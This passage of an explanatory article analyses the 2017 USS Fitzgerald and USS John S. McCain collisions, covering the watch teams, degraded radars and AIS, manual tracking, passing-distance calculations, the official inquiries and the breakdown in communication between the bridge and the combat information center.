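# Watch teams in the 2017 USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collisions, and what they show about skill under automation

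## The two collisions and the teams on watch

In the summer of 2017 two United States Navy destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships in Asian waters about nine weeks apart. Seventeen American sailors died. Both destroyers carried several radars, electronic charts and Aegis, the Navy's computerized air-defense system, yet both hit large ships on calm seas in good visibility. The collisions raise the question of whether people who supervise automated systems, in the Navy or elsewhere, lose the skills they need when they have to do the work themselves. For these two crews, the answer depends on what each person on watch was doing that night and with which equipment.

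The Fitzgerald left its home port of Yokosuka, Japan, late on the morning of 16 June, bound for the Philippines. Early the next morning the container ship ACX Crystal hit its starboard (right) side, about 12 nautical miles from the Irouzaki lighthouse on the Izu Peninsula. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Marine Accident Investigation Report* (2019) times the collision at 01:30:34, when the Crystal's voyage recorder picked up the sound. The Philippine-flagged Crystal was 728 feet long, compared with the destroyer's 505, and was heading for Tokyo at about 18.5 knots. According to the collision report that the US Navy later released, the Crystal's underwater bow tore a hole of roughly 13 by 17 feet, and water flooded a sleeping compartment where seven sailors died. The officer in charge on the destroyer's bridge had recognized the danger too late to avoid the collision.

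The McCain, a ship of the same class and home port as the Fitzgerald, was approaching Singapore before dawn on 21 August. It was overtaking the Alnic MC, a Liberian-flag tanker about 600 feet long, in the westbound lane of the Singapore Strait. A muddled transfer of steering and throttle controls on the McCain's bridge then sent it turning left across the tanker's path. The ships collided just before 05:24, about 4.6 nautical miles from Horsburgh Lighthouse, according to the Singapore Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The tanker's bow opened a hole 28 feet across in the destroyer's port (left) side. Ten sailors died, all from one sleeping compartment, and 48 others needed medical treatment. No one died on the merchant ship in either collision.

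### The bridge and the combat information center

A destroyer's crew drives the ship from the bridge, where they can see another ship through the windows and judge from its lights roughly which way it is heading. Sailors in the combat information center (CIC), a room without windows, can measure that heading. They work at consoles, where they combine what the ship's sensors detect, direct its weapons, and give the bridge what the newspaper Navy Times (2019) calls an "extra set of electronic eyes". Each team has information the other lacks, so the arrangement works only if they talk to each other.

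On the bridge, the officer of the deck (OOD) is responsible for the ship's safe navigation during a watch, usually while the commanding officer is elsewhere. A junior officer of the deck assists by watching traffic and making recommendations. The conning officer gives the rudder and engine orders, and the helmsman carries them out at the wheel. On the McCain, the helmsman ordinarily worked the throttles too, but in demanding waters a second sailor at the next console, the lee helmsman, could take them over. A boatswain's mate of the watch supervises the enlisted sailors on the bridge, and lookouts search the horizon by eye.

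The senior officer on watch in the CIC is the tactical action officer (TAO), who is concerned with air defense and any other threat to the ship. The surface warfare coordinator (SUWC) has a narrower job, tracking ships on the water. Radar operators tune the sets, pick out echoes and follow them. The surface picture is what all these people know at a given moment about where nearby ships are and where they are heading.

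The Navy adds people to the watch when a ship is near shallow water. The McCain's captain set this larger team, called the modified navigation detail, at 04:18, more than an hour before the ship hit the tanker. The detail added a navigation evaluator and a shipping officer, whose specific duty was to help manage the ship's position relative to other vessels.

The watch team should advise the OOD about nearby ships. The US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), a study of that year's four surface-ship accidents and their wider causes, describes the watchstanders on the bridge and in the CIC as "primary advisors to the OOD for the safe navigation of the ship". A radar operator who finds a ship on a converging course should therefore make sure the SUWC knows, and the CIC should give the bridge the ship's bearing, range and expected passing distance without being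 asked. The junior officer of the deck and the lookouts report what they see. The OOD decides what to do, but must also report some matters upward. For example, the Fitzgerald's standing orders required the OOD to call the captain about any ship expected to pass within 3 nautical miles.

The bridge also has to keep the CIC informed, because operators in a windowless room cannot know what the OOD has seen or intends to do next. On the McCain, a lookout posted on the bridge told the CIC how fast the tanker was closing, and the CIC relayed that to the bridge, but this happened about a minute before the impact, far too late to help.

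### From a radar echo to a passing distance

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and detects their echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. Rain and sea waves also return echoes, so an operator has to adjust the radar to suppress this clutter without suppressing ships. A badly tuned radar can fail to show a large ship.

A single radar echo gives the crew a contact, which shows that an object is there but not where it is going. To compute its course and speed, they need a track, a series of its positions over time. In manual tracking, an operator repeatedly marks the contact's new position. In automatic tracking, the radar's processor follows the echo and updates the track itself. A common version on merchant ships, the automatic radar plotting aid, also computes how close each ship will pass and sounds an alarm if the distance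 is too small.

Tracking ships by hand takes much more work than tracking them automatically. Rear Admiral Brian Fort, who led an internal Navy investigation of the Fitzgerald collision, testified that a petty officer in its CIC had pressed a button 1,000 times in an hour to follow four or five ships. Navy Times reported from the hearing that the same radar, the SPS-67, could have followed 50 contacts automatically. The McCain's radar team also switched off the SPS-67's automatic tracking at about 04:36 and followed contacts by hand from then on. Both crews were thus doing the job by hand on the main surface radar, which complicates any simple account in which they forgot how to watch traffic while a computer did it for them.

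The most important information the OOD gets from a track is the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed. Sailors can find it with a pencil on a maneuvering board, a sheet printed with bearing lines and range rings around a central point that represents their own ship. They plot the contact's position at two or more times, draw a line through the marks and extend it past the center. The shortest distance from the center to that line is the CPA. By adding an arrow for their own course and speed, they can also find the other ship's true course and speed.

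The geometry fits in one formula. Own ship and two plotted positions of the contact form a triangle, and writing its area in two ways gives

$$\text{CPA} = \frac{R_1 \, R_2 \, \sin(\Delta\beta)}{d}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two ranges, $\Delta\beta$ is the change in bearing between them, and $d$ is how far the contact has moved relative to own ship. If the bearing does not change, the sine is zero and so is the CPA. This is why sailors learn that constant bearing with decreasing range means collision. (The bearing has to be a compass bearing. One measured from the ship's own bow shifts whenever the ship turns.)

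The Japan Transport Safety Board worked out bearings and ranges for the Fitzgerald and the Crystal, which can be used in the formula. From about 01:24 to 01:27, the range fell from 3.93 to 2.24 nautical miles while the bearing moved by 0.7 degrees. That gives a CPA of about 0.06 nautical miles, or 130 yards, which is less than the length of either ship. The figure is rough because the method assumes steady courses, and the Fitzgerald was easing about ten degrees to starboard during those minutes. The OOD expected the Crystal to pass 1,500 yards away. In that case, the bearing would have changed by about 8 degrees over the same closing distance, and a watchstander with a compass and a clock could have distinguished that from a change of less than one degree.

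The Automatic Identification System (AIS) can make much of this work unnecessary. Ships fitted with it broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, and a receiver displays the data. All three merchant ships crossing the Fitzgerald's path were transmitting, but neither destroyer was, and international rules exempt warships from carrying the equipment. When the Crystal's watch officer first noticed the Fitzgerald, at about 01:25 and three miles off, it therefore appeared as a radar echo with no AIS label. The Alnic's master found no AIS data for the McCain either and had to estimate its speed from the trail it left on his radar. AIS displays can also be hard to use in crowded waters. Minutes before the McCain's collision, supervisors on watch reported that the ship's AIS display of the strait was so cluttered that it was "useless".

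### Who had to give way

The international collision regulations, which sailors call the rules of the road, determine which ship must keep clear when two ships under engine power are crossing and risk colliding. The ship that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way ship, which must keep clear and, if it can, avoid passing ahead. The other, the stand-on ship, holds its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will be, and takes action itself if the give-way ship does nothing.

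The Fitzgerald was heading roughly south, and the Crystal was coming from the west on its starboard side. The destroyer therefore had to give way to the Crystal and to the two other merchant ships nearby. The Crystal's watch officer understood this and expected the other ship to turn. When it did not, he flashed a signal lamp. The regulations prescribe a warning of at least five short whistle blasts, and the Japanese investigators noted that the lamp did not count as that warning. Neither ship sounded the blasts or called the other by radio.

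In the Singapore Strait, the McCain also had the duty to keep clear, but under a different rule. An overtaking ship must stay out of the way of the one it overtakes, and the McCain was moving at nearly twice the tanker's speed.

### What Aegis does and does not do

*Collision at Sea*, a post on the MV Dirona boating blog, notes that the Fitzgerald ran into a freighter even though its combat system, Aegis, could track hundreds of incoming targets at once. This is much less puzzling once air defense is separated from the job of avoiding other ships. Aegis joins a powerful radar, the SPY-1, to computers that detect aircraft and missiles, track them, rank them as threats and guide the weapons that shoot them down. Its operators can let it do much of this with little intervention, because an incoming missile leaves only seconds for a decision.

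Merchant traffic is slow by comparison, and the crew handled it with other tools: the SPS-67, a separate radar display on the bridge, AIS, electronic charts, and lookouts. The CIC's displays can show tracks of surface ships alongside aircraft, but Aegis doesn't work out which ship has to give way or give rudder orders. People had to do both, and some of their tools were old. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review recommended replacing aging surface-search radars sooner.

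So Aegis cannot have eroded the watch teams' skill at avoiding merchant ships by doing that work for them. An indirect effect is more plausible. The Comprehensive Review found that seamanship and navigation compete for time and attention with a growing list of tactical duties, including missile defense. A crew could lack practice in navigation because the combat systems took up its training time, which is different from losing a skill because a machine has taken it over. The McCain needs separate treatment on one point, because its steering and throttles ran through a computerized system, commissioned in 2016.

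### The inquiries and their limits

Much of the public record consists of documents the Navy wrote for release. The Navy ran three investigations into each collision: one by the command, one to prepare for claims under maritime law, and one to establish whether the sailors had died in the line of duty. Only the line-of-duty investigation was not legally privileged, and its purpose was narrow. The Navy released the Fitzgerald's line-of-duty report in August 2017. *U.S. Navy Releases Initial Report on Fitzgerald Collision* (The Maritime Executive, 2017) noted that it contained little about the cause. The Chief of Naval Operations kept the other two investigations privileged, citing future litigation, and authorized a separate public report on each collision. Both were released on 1 November 2017.

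The two public reports give timelines and list failures. They deliberately leave out the other ships' mistakes. "The Navy is not concerned about the mistakes made by CRYSTAL," one reads, and the other has the same line about the Alnic, though both add that such mistakes may have been factors. They also describe the crews at only a single moment. The US Navy found that the Fitzgerald's officers had an "unsatisfactory level of knowledge" of the rules of the road, but did not record whether those officers had ever known them better. Skill decay, the loss of an ability a person once had, can't be identified without that earlier measurement.

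The Comprehensive Review came out a day later. Admiral Phil Davidson's command ran it, and a team of 34 had 60 days to examine the four major accidents of 2017 and others going back ten years. It is the fullest account of how training, scheduling and equipment affected what happened on watch. But the Navy was reviewing itself, and the team did not have time for some subjects, including how well the Navy accounts for training when it buys new equipment.

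Fort's report is the richest source on the Fitzgerald's CIC, but the Navy did not intend it for the public. Fort signed it about six weeks after the collision, partly to help government lawyers defend against lawsuits. Navy Times obtained a copy and published its contents in January 2019 together with court testimony, so readers have only the findings the newspaper selected. Those findings still change the explanation for why the crew did not use AIS. The public report faults the Fitzgerald's supervisors, but Fort's report describes a crew that had adapted to a broken tool. He found that sailors avoided the AIS laptop because it kept crashing.

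The Coast Guard carried out both inquiries on behalf of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB did assess the merchant ships. Its *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* names the destroyer's failure to act early as the probable cause, but says the Crystal's watch officer was among the contributing factors because he detected the warship late and did too little once in doubt. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* names a lack of effective oversight of the McCain, a failure above the level of the bridge team, as the probable cause of that collision.

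The foreign investigators had less access. Singapore's relied on what the US Navy told them and on redacted statements from the Coast Guard. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japan's investigators were not allowed to interview the Fitzgerald's crew. They used written statements that the Coast Guard had taken from the captain and three bridge officers, and they could not check the layout of the destroyer's bridge equipment or its watch schedule. They did have a track of the Fitzgerald, recovered from the radar recording of another container ship nearby, which the Navy's public account lacks. That track shows the destroyer turning gradually from about 190 to 200 degrees after 01:24, at a little under 20 knots. The Navy's narrative has it holding 190 degrees at 20 knots, and the NTSB gives its speed as about 22.

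## How the Fitzgerald lost track of the ships around it

The Fitzgerald's captain left the bridge at about 23:00 on 16 June, and the executive officer and the navigator soon followed. The watch team that had come on duty by 22:00 was left to take the ship across the sea approaches to Tokyo. For half an hour they kept to 16 knots because the traffic was dense. At 23:45 they turned to 230 degrees and sped up to 20 knots, although the traffic was getting heavier. The Japan Transport Safety Board attributed the increase in speed to the ship's night orders, which called for four hours at 20 knots instead of the originally planned 16 to make time for engineering training.

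The US Navy timeline lists six encounters with merchant ships between 23:50 and 01:08. They involved 14 ships within 3 nautical miles, though some ships may appear twice. The watch team did not work out the course and speed of any of them. The officer of the deck should have called the captain each time, but she called him only once, at about 00:34, to report four ships passing 1,500 yards off the port side. He gave no specific order in reply. The Navy found that the crew held no radar contact on those four ships, although according to the Japanese account, she read off a passing distance for them.

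At 01:08, 22 minutes before it hit the Crystal, the Fitzgerald crossed the bow of another ship on its starboard side. The Navy put the distance at about 650 yards, while Japanese investigators put it at 0.6 to 0.7 nautical miles, about twice as far. It was a close call at either distance. The other ship was almost certainly a coastal cement tanker whose watch officer had been trying to get the destroyer's attention. The tanker's master told the Japanese investigators that this officer flashed a searchlight seven times at about 00:52 and saw no reaction. The tanker then turned away to starboard, and the officer flashed the light seven more times.

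Rear Admiral Fort testified that the sailors in the CIC remembered "four to five tracks and nothing within 10,000 yards", according to a USNI News article reposted on the blog taxlaw4all (2018). Ships had been passing well inside that distance, about 5 nautical miles, for over an hour. The CIC and bridge teams were barely talking, so neither corrected the other.

### Twenty minutes of warning

At 01:10 the Crystal was 11 nautical miles away, ahead and to starboard. Watchstanders tried to start a radar track on it and failed. By 01:25 it was 3 nautical miles away. Those two distances are enough to work out when the ships would meet:

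$$\text{closing speed} = \frac{11 - 3}{15/60} = 32 \text{ knots}$$

$$\text{time left at 01:25} = \frac{3}{32} \times 60 \approx 5.6 \text{ minutes}$$

By that calculation, the ships would have met at about 01:30:37, three seconds after the recorded time of the collision. The data are not precise enough to expect so close a match, because the Navy gave both distances in whole miles, and an error of half a mile at 01:25 would shift the result by about a minute. But the Japanese investigators' positions, which come from different records, also give about 32 knots from 01:20 to 01:24, and slightly more after that.

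At a closing speed of 32 knots, the gap shrank by more than 1,000 yards every minute. The OOD could use that speed to estimate when the ships would meet, but not whether they would collide, because a ship that will pass half a mile clear closes at nearly the same rate until the last minute or two. To judge the risk of collision, she also needed a track or a series of compass bearings. She had time to get them, since closing 11 nautical miles at that speed takes more than 20 minutes and the next attempt to plot the Crystal came only seven minutes after the failed one.

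### The plot at 01:17

At 01:17 the OOD plotted a radar track on a ship she took to be the Crystal, and calculated that it would pass 1,500 yards off the starboard side. The US Navy wrote that it did not know whether she had plotted the Crystal or another ship.

The Japanese report makes a mix-up between two container ships likely. By its account, the OOD had noticed both on her radar at about 01:05 and expected to pass about 1,500 yards ahead of the nearer one. She could not get a passing distance for the farther one, the Crystal, because its echo kept dropping from the screen.

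The recorded positions of the three ships also indicate that the OOD's calculation fits the nearer container ship, not the Crystal. At 01:17 the two container ships were only about 11 degrees apart on the destroyer's starboard bow, the Crystal at 7.5 nautical miles and the other at 6.4. If all three ships had held the courses and speeds they had just before 01:17, the nearer ship would have passed about 1,600 yards away on the starboard side. The Crystal would have crossed ahead of the Fitzgerald and passed on the port side.

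Even a plot of the right ship would have gone out of date at once. At about 01:17 the Crystal's watch officer changed his autopilot course from 88 to 69 degrees, and the OOD did not notice the turn. At about 01:24 she began a small turn of her own, from 190 to 200 degrees, to follow the planned route. The Japan Transport Safety Board recorded enough positions and bearings to estimate what each turn did to the CPA:

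| Period | Fitzgerald's course | Crystal's course | CPA if both had held on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 01:17 | about 189° | about 87° | about 1,200 yards, Crystal crossing ahead |
| 01:20 to 01:24 | about 189° | about 70° | about 750 yards, Crystal passing astern |
| 01:24 to 01:27 | easing to 200° | about 70° | about 130 yards |

On these figures, the ships would have narrowly missed each other if the Fitzgerald had stayed on its old course, and the ten-degree correction put them on a collision course. The distances are rough, because the destroyer's positions come from another ship's radar recording and the Navy's narrative leaves out the turn to 200 degrees. But the Crystal's bearing supports the same conclusion, since it drifted by almost two degrees in the four minutes before the correction and by less than one degree in the three minutes after it began. A good track on the Crystal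 could have shown the OOD that she was turning into its path, but she didn't have one, and to her the turn was an ordinary correction to stay on her route.

Between those two turns, the junior officer of the deck spotted the danger by eye. At 01:20 she reported that she could see the Crystal and that its course would cross the Fitzgerald's. At 01:22 she sighted it again and recommended slowing down. The OOD answered that slowing would complicate the contact picture. Based on the recorded positions, slowing to 10 knots then would have let the Crystal cross ahead with roughly half a nautical mile to spare, ignoring the time the Fitzgerald needed to lose speed. The lookouts were watching only the port side, so they were no help.

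### The last orders

By 01:25 the OOD could see the Crystal approaching fast, and she considered turning right to 240 degrees. The Japanese investigators found her radar so poorly adjusted that clutter hid ships between 2 and 3 nautical miles away, and the Crystal was just entering that range. The watch team was also following two other merchant ships and had calculated that one of them posed a risk of collision.

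At about 01:27 she ordered the right turn, meaning to pass between the two container ships. In theory, the turn would have left about half a nautical mile on either side. Within a minute she cancelled the order and called for full speed and a rapid left turn. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review called these orders improper. The crew did not carry them out until 01:29, when the boatswain's mate of the watch took over the wheel.

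The last-minute maneuvering orders had almost no effect. The radar recording from the other container ship shows the Fitzgerald still on a course of 200 degrees at 19.9 knots at 01:30:27, seven seconds before the impact. Nobody had sounded the collision alarm, so the sailors asleep below had no warning.

### Radars that the crew could not adjust

The OOD made her decisions using displays that showed her too little. The Fitzgerald's main surface-search radar, the SPS-67, needs regular adjustment. The US Navy's fact sheet *AN/SPS-67(V) Radar Set* (2021) describes a current version whose operator uses a control unit in the CIC to choose a long, medium or short pulse and one of two antenna speeds. Long pulses reach farther, while short ones make it easier to tell apart ships close together. The Navy assigns the radar's tactical operation to a CIC sailor as a "collateral duty", on top of other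 work.

The Navy listed the Fitzgerald's SPS-67 radar as operational on the eve of the collision, but Fort found that it was degraded. Navy Times' *The ghost in the Fitz's machine* gives the details from his report and testimony. The CIC's remote control for the radar was broken, and someone had covered a dead button with masking tape. The crew had opened a work order for new buttons 194 days before the collision, but Fort's team could not find a casualty report, the formal notice that tells commands ashore about a fault.

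The control unit was out of order, so the CIC could not adjust its own main radar. Sailors there had to ask people elsewhere on the ship to do it, and Fort testified that they had "zero communication" with other departments about such things. Most of those he interviewed did not know that the unit was out of order or what it would have let them do.

Poor tuning was a separate problem from broken parts. One watchstander told Fort's investigators that he had routinely seen the radars so badly adjusted that ships visible to the eye did not show up. Another had seen sailors ask a supervisor how to tune the radar and be told "do it how you like it". Some used the rain adjustment when there was no rain, which can suppress weak echoes from ships as well as those from rain. One watchstander called to complain that the radar was not acquiring targets, when he did not know how to make it acquire one.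 Any of these mistakes could have caused the failed attempt to track the Crystal at 01:10, but it isn't clear which, if any, did.

The bridge had a second radar, the SPS-73. The US Navy's *AN/SPS-73(V)12 Radar Set* (2021) says it can hold 200 tracks and meets the same international standard as the automatic plotting aids on merchant ships. On the Fitzgerald, according to a passage reproduced on the blog Time Machine Go, technicians were constantly fixing it. It sometimes showed the destroyer heading the wrong way, and at other times it locked up and they had to shut it down. The Navy had planned to replace its worn antenna in April 2017 but postponed the work when it sent the ship to patrol near North Korea. A third radar, meant for combat, was slow to pick up targets, and notes on its repair report read "Declared hopeless".

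Other equipment was failing too. The electronic chart system on the bridge would lock up and take several minutes to reset, and technicians had taken parts from the captain's set to keep it running. A radar console had been out of order for at least four months. One of the "Bright Bridge" consoles, which are supposed to show the CIC's picture of nearby ships on the bridge, had also been stripped of parts for another. In April 2017 the Navy canceled a technicians' visit to look at the chart system because it wanted the ship at sea.

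### A thousand button presses an hour

The SPS-67 could track ships automatically, but the crew had switched the function off. They told Fort's investigators they "don't want to mess it up". Lieutenant Commander Ritarsha Furqan, who left the Fitzgerald before the collision, testified that there was "a ghost in the machine": automatic tracking malfunctioned at sea, but technicians could not reproduce the problem in port, and nobody fixed it.

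Accounts differ on whether the Fitzgerald's radar could track other ships automatically. Longreads' *The Navy Declines to Respond* (2019) summarizes an investigation by the news organization ProPublica and describes the radar as one that "can't automatically track other ships". ProPublica had good sources, having obtained two confidential reports on the collisions, with more than 13,000 pages of documents, photos and interview transcripts. But a passage quoted on the USNI Blog's *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see* is milder, describing a radar that "was supposed to" follow tracks automatically. All of this fits best with Fort's version, in which the function existed but had an intermittent fault, and the crew stopped using it altogether.

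That left the CIC's petty officer marking four or five ships by hand. His 1,000 button presses an hour came to one every 3.6 seconds, and each ship got a new mark every 14 to 18 seconds. This type of radar's antenna turns once every two or four seconds, so he was pressing about once per turn at the slower speed. At that rate, following the 50 ships the radar could have tracked automatically would have taken more than 10,000 presses an hour. Fort testified that this was a lot of activity but not "vigilant activity". A sailor who spends the watch re-marking old contacts has little attention left for finding new ones or noticing that a ship is on a steady bearing.

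Automatic tracking would have freed the petty officer to look for other contacts, but it might not have prevented the collision. An automatic tracker needs a steady echo to follow, and the Crystal's echo kept disappearing from the OOD's display. If the SPS-67 was tuned badly enough to cause this, automatic tracking would probably have lost the Crystal too, and the crew would still have needed to adjust the radar properly.

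### The laptop behind the consoles

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) does not depend on radar tuning, so it could have shown the crew ships that the radar missed. The US Navy blamed the Fitzgerald's key supervisors for not using it, while Fort traced this to the crash-prone laptop it ran on. The laptop sat behind other consoles in the combat information center, and the crew could not move it because jostling a cable shorted out the system. Furqan testified that the equipment was on loan to the ship, which limited how far the crew could maintain or upgrade it. The laptop would lock up and reject the correct password until someone rebooted it. At least once it failed completely, and the crew waited for a replacement to arrive by mail.

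The US Navy's review team found that the SPS-73 radar on the Fitzgerald's bridge could not take in AIS data, so the OOD could not see other ships' names, courses and speeds on the radar screen she was using. This was partly deliberate. When the Navy delivered its first integrated bridge systems in 2011, it initially barred AIS from connecting to them because it worried about cyberattacks. Technical problems then hampered the connection on one ship after another.

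Fort's explanation makes the supervisors look less careless, but it does not clear them. In the account reposted on taxlaw4all, the Crystal appeared on the CIC's AIS that night suddenly and already dangerously close. The CIC learned of the collision course only about a minute before the impact. The Crystal was broadcasting its position during the approach, and AIS signals normally carry much farther than the distance at which it appeared. So either the laptop had been frozen until then, or it was working and nobody was looking at it. If it was working, sailors who believed nothing was within 10,000 yards would have seen they were wrong by glancing at it every few minutes.

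### Broken equipment or operators who did not understand it

Navy officials disagreed about how much the equipment mattered. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review found that none of the causal factors in the four accidents of 2017 involved the condition of equipment. That finding does not rule out equipment as a contributing factor, because the Review called a factor causal only if correcting it would have interrupted the chain of events, and "contributing" if correcting it might have prevented the accident. The same chapter reports that both the SPS-67 and SPS-73 radars on cruisers and destroyers based overseas had fallen short of the Navy's availability standards for two years.

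By that test, the review team was probably right about the Fitzgerald. A well-tuned radar would have given the officer of the deck the correct passing distance for the Crystal, rather than the 1,500 yards she believed, and that might have changed her mind. But a colleague told her at 01:20 that the Crystal would cross their path and advised her at 01:22 to slow down, and she kept going. Broken equipment also didn't force anyone to post lookouts on only one side, or to skip working out the courses of ships they could see through the windows, which required only a compass, a clock and a maneuvering board.

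The blog Romeo Squared (2019) similarly argues that the SUWC was derelict because he failed to compare the radars with AIS and the ship's cameras, which clearly showed ships that the radars did not. This is persuasive about the cameras but less so about AIS, given the state of the laptop. A SUWC can also only compare sources if he suspects that one of them is wrong, and the CIC's empty picture looked the same as a correct picture would on a quiet night.

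The Navy's own lawyers and commanders also disagreed about the TAO's case. Fort concluded that she had been derelict in her duties. The officer who presided over her preliminary hearing heard the same evidence and recommended against a court-martial. Navy Times reported that the admiral in charge of discipline for both collisions overruled him.

Bad equipment and poor knowledge are hard to separate because each made the other worse. A sailor who has never seen a properly tuned radar can't tell that his is faulty, so he doesn't report it and nobody repairs it. The US Navy's review team found evidence of this across the surface fleet. When inspectors watched crews carry out maintenance, they found that the ships' own records listed, on average, only 18 percent of the defects. The team also found that cruisers, destroyers and minesweepers began inspections of their navigation equipment with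 an average of 35 deficiencies, while submarines, with the same basic equipment, began with 6. Experts told the team that submarine technicians both operate and maintain their equipment and tend to be more proficient. The comparison suggests that crews who understand their equipment also keep it in better repair, though it doesn't prove this, because submarines differ from destroyers in other ways.

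Most of the Fitzgerald's crew had joined shortly after the ship left dry dock in early 2017, so its faults seemed normal to them. Fort described them as "living in a world that had been accepted". Too few technicians and too little sleep made the faults even harder to fix. The Fitzgerald had also nearly collided with another ship in mid-May, but its leaders made no effort to find out why.

The cruiser USS Lake Champlain, which collided with a South Korean fishing boat in May 2017, had a similar mix of problems. Its crew had only intermittent contact with the boat because operators used the radar incorrectly and a backup set was out of order. But the ships collided even though the crew had the boat on radar and AIS and lookouts had seen it. This is good reason to doubt that working sensors alone would have prevented the Fitzgerald's collision, although they would have given the OOD a much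 better chance of avoiding it.

### Newer radars and rules for AIS

Before 2017, the Navy was already developing the Next Generation Surface Search Radar to replace both surface radars, but the Comprehensive Review team found that a lack of money had delayed it. In the fiscal year of the collisions, the Navy also moved the SPS-73 program into what it calls "caretaker status". The team recommended that the Navy fully fund the new radar and, in the meantime, buy one common commercial radar for all surface ships.

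The Navy then sped the program up, citing the investigations into the two collisions in its fiscal 2024 budget documents, according to DefenseScoop's *In wake of fatal collisions, Navy accelerates software-defined radar deployments* (2023). The new radar replaces both the SPS-67 and the SPS-73, and the Pentagon says in a fact sheet that it "reduces watchstander workload". Progress was gradual. Nearly six years after the collisions, the Navy planned to buy 200 systems and had previously funded 35. In December 2024 it signed another production contract, worth $83.8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Ultra Electronics for next-generation software-defined surface-search radar* (2024). It was still placing orders in October 2025, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy continues orders for software-defined surface-search radar to replenish surface warship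 sensors* (2025), which lists better detection of targets in clutter among the radar's purposes. Better detection would help with the problem the OOD had at 01:25, if the operators know how to use the new controls.

Newer destroyers, from hull number 119 on, carry the SPQ-9B radar instead of the SPS-67. It automatically detects and tracks ships and low-flying missiles. The SPQ-9B was designed in the 1990s, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in September 2025 the Navy was preparing a competition to replace it. The Navy had not yet said when it would request formal proposals.

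In 2017, the US Navy's review team recommended that each fleet commander immediately set a policy for ships to transmit and use AIS in heavy traffic, and left the details to the fleets. The team also wanted the Navy to update the AIS laptops, or give crews hand-held units with their own charts and AIS, by the end of March 2018. The international AIS requirement does not cover warships, so a destroyer's duty to transmit depends on the Navy's own orders.

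## What the combat information center and the bridge told each other

The Fitzgerald's bridge and combat information center teams told each other nothing about the ships around them from the start of their watch at 22:00 until the collision three and a half hours later, according to Defense News' *The Drift*, which printed long extracts from Rear Admiral Fort's report. This lack of communication made the radar faults much more dangerous, because the teams were looking at different displays and each had information that could have corrected the other.

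### How the two teams should check each other

The Navy has the bridge and the combat information center (CIC) do the same calculation separately. Each team takes at least three bearings and ranges on a ship that will pass nearby and plots them on a maneuvering board. The third mark shows whether the other ship has held its course, since any two marks make a straight line. The CIC also keeps a larger plot called the dead reckoning trace, where a sailor draws the destroyer's path and the positions of other ships on a roll of paper.

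If another ship could be dangerous, the combat information center sends the bridge a contact report and recommends a course and speed to avoid it. The officer of the deck compares this recommendation with the one the bridge worked out itself. If the two disagree, someone has made a mistake, and there is usually still time to find it.

The Fitzgerald's captain put this method into his orders for the night. Both teams had to keep maneuvering boards on any ship expected to pass within 10,000 yards. The OOD also had to call him about any ship due to pass within 3 nautical miles by the time it was 10,000 yards away or 20 minutes from its closest approach, whichever came first. The Crystal, closing at 32 knots, reached the 20-minute mark at about 01:10 and came within 10,000 yards at about 01:21, so the call was due at about 01:10. At 01:17, the OOD mistakenly plotted that the ship would pass at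 1,500 yards, which also required a call.

The US Navy's Comprehensive Review requires everyone from the most junior sailor to the captain to speak up when they see a departure from procedure or a dangerous situation developing. The Navy calls this duty "forceful backup". The review also tells commanders, whatever their own rank and experience, to keep encouraging their subordinates to do it.

### A quiet night in the CIC

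Lieutenant Natalie Combs, the tactical action officer, was in charge of the watch team in the Fitzgerald's combat information center (CIC) that night. Under her, Lieutenant Irian Woodley, the surface warfare coordinator, led the surface team, which included a surface watch supervisor and radar operators. A CIC watch officer and a CIC watch supervisor also reported to Combs.

Woodley made no contact reports or recommendations during the watch. Stars and Stripes' *Fitzgerald collision hearing brings ship's ongoing radar problems into focus* describes the evidence at the preliminary hearing for Woodley and Combs. Fort testified that 13 ships had come close enough to need tracking, and that Woodley's team had tracked none of them. Data from the two ships showed that the Crystal had been tracking 25 to 30 vessels before the collision, while the Fitzgerald was tracking four or five. Combs had used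 her console 13 times that night, but not in the last hour and 13 minutes.

Fort concluded that she could have given her full attention to surface traffic, because the Fitzgerald was too close to land to transmit with its SPY-1 air-defense radar. He inferred that she had most likely spent the watch on her department's paperwork, since investigators found a lot of it near her seat, but nobody he interviewed could remember what she had been doing.

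The CIC had better information than its radar provided. A camera operator who reported to Woodley told investigators that he had seen at least 80 contacts. Defense News' *Fitzgerald Revisited* (2020) quotes the NTSB's finding that he apparently did not share this with the others. The CIC's electronic chart display also showed the ships that the OOD was tracking on the bridge radar, so the CIC watch officer and watch supervisor could have noticed, without calling anyone, that the bridge had more ships than they did, and at closer range. Fort faulted them for never asking why.

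In the last half hour before the collision, Woodley, the SUWC, and the CIC watch supervisor each left for a ten-minute restroom break. The US Navy's review team found that Woodley left without a relief and came back only minutes before the impact. This broke a basic rule of watchstanding, but it probably made little difference, because he had reported nothing in the three hours before he left. When the Crystal finally appeared on AIS, he had a sailor point the camera of the Fitzgerald's 5-inch gun at it, and the container ship's bow filled the monitor seconds before the impact.

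### Why the bridge did not ask

The bridge team did not ask the CIC for help either. The OOD admitted in court that she should have talked to the CIC, but said she "had low confidence in certain [CIC] watch standers". The USNI News article reposted on taxlaw4all adds that Woodley had given her poor information before. The executive officer did not completely trust the OOD, and he told the Coast Guard that he had put Woodley in the CIC to back up a bridge team that wasn't the strongest. His plan depended on the OOD listening to Woodley, even though she had little confidence in him.

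A commentary quoted by Romeo Squared claims that the OOD walked through the CIC before her watch and saw that it was tracking almost no ships on radar. If that is right, she had good reason to distrust the CIC's picture from the start, but also to get someone to fix it or to tell the captain that she would be crossing a shipping lane without a working backup.

Her distrust explains why she might not have relied on the CIC's answers, but even a wrong answer would have been useful. If the CIC had reported nothing within 10,000 yards while she could see ships' lights, she would have known at once that its radar needed attention.

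### The advice to slow down

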